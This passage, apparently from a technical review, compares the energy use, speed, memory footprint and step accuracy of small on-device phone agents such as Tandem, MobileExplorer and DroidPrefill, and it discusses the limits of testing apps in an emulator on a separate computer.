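| llama.cpp, NPU | 1.91 | 15.1 |
| llama.cpp, graphics processor | 5.21 | 33.0 |
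| llama.cpp, main processor | 21.2 | 86.2 |

Chen, Ni and colleagues then had the agent do 100 real tasks in 17 apps installed on the phone, with the model choosing every action. The whole phone, including the screen and the apps, used 20.1 joules per step with Tandem and 25.2 with llama.cpp. A 15-step task with Tandem would therefore use about 300 joules, less than half a per cent of the roughly 69,000 joules stored in a 5,000 mAh battery.

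An agent that generates more text would use much more energy. If T3A+ drew the same 9 watts that Tandem's phone drew while running the model, each of its 24-second steps would use about 220 joules, and 15 steps would use nearly 5% of the battery. This is a rough estimate because the power and step time were measured on different phones.

Keeping a model loaded between tasks also uses energy because it keeps the NPU awake. This raised the phone's power draw with the screen off from 0.25 to 0.76 watts. Keeping the model ready for five minutes after a task used as much energy as 12 to 15 text steps, or about one more task. Unloading the model avoided this but delayed the start of the next task by nine seconds. Tandem lets the NPU sleep while the model stays in memory, which reduced the power draw to 0.22 watts.

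Over ten minutes of continuous requests without cooling, heat slowed the average step from 1.18 seconds in the first minute to 1.43 in the last, an increase of 21%. The main speed comparisons on this phone used an external cooler, which a person carrying a phone does not have.

The researchers measured the resources the agent used on real tasks, but they give no success rate, so it is unclear how well it worked. On 510 recorded steps, the model chose the correct action 52.0% of the time from text and 56.3% with a screenshot. Shrinking the screenshot to 256 tokens, less than a quarter of the usual number, left accuracy at 56.5% and more than halved the time. This is encouraging after Dong and Jiang's trouble with small images, but accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to how many whole tasks the agent would finish.

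### When the apps run on another computer

Dong and Jiang, Park and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all ran the apps for their AndroidWorld tests in an emulator on a separate computer. The computer sent each screen to the phone, which ran the model and sent back the chosen action. This let them keep AndroidWorld's resets and automatic checks while timing the model on a real phone. Dong and Jiang's phone also read the accessibility tree and built the prompt.

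In this set-up, the phone does not have to run the app that the agent is operating. On a user's phone, the app and the model share the same memory. A 4B model with 2.9 GB of parameters leaves less room for a shopping or video app, and Android closes background processes when memory runs low, so the agent could lose its model or return to an app that has restarted and lost a half-filled form. Neither problem would show up in an emulator on a computer with plenty of memory.

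The same arrangement makes MobileExplorer look better than it would if the phone did all the work. Its extra taps opened screens on the other computer while the phone ran the model, so the two jobs did not compete for the phone's processor. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by running a few tasks on a physical phone, with pop-ups, phone calls and videos playing in the background. MobileExplorer stayed faster than its baseline and did at least as well, but they repeated each kind of task only a few times.

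Two groups measured a complete agent on one device. DroidPrefill averaged 5.0 seconds per step on a sample of tasks on a physical phone, including the time the apps took to respond. This suggests that the split set-up did not badly distort its speed. Dong and Jiang present the test as a check that the system works, not as a measure of accuracy. Tandem's developers replayed recorded requests while other apps were on the screen. Playing a video or scrolling through a feed slowed Tandem by about 1% at most, while a live camera preview slowed it by 17%.

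Nearly all of these phones are expensive recent models. The Galaxy S26 Ultra, the OnePlus 13T and the OnePlus 15 have 16 GB of memory, and the Galaxy S24 and the Xiaomi 15 have 12 GB. Dong and Jiang tested only Qualcomm's NPUs, and they leave heat and energy use over long runs to future work.

The main exception is the Redmi K50, an older phone with a MediaTek chip, which MobiInfer includes in its tests. MAI-UI-2B ran on it with about 31% less memory, the same saving as on the newer phones, which shows that a 2B agent can fit on an older device. For a 4B agent on a phone without a fast NPU, the closest evidence is Tandem's energy measurements on the main processor. Each step took 21 seconds, or more than five minutes for 15 steps, on a flagship chip that is probably faster than the one in a cheap phone.
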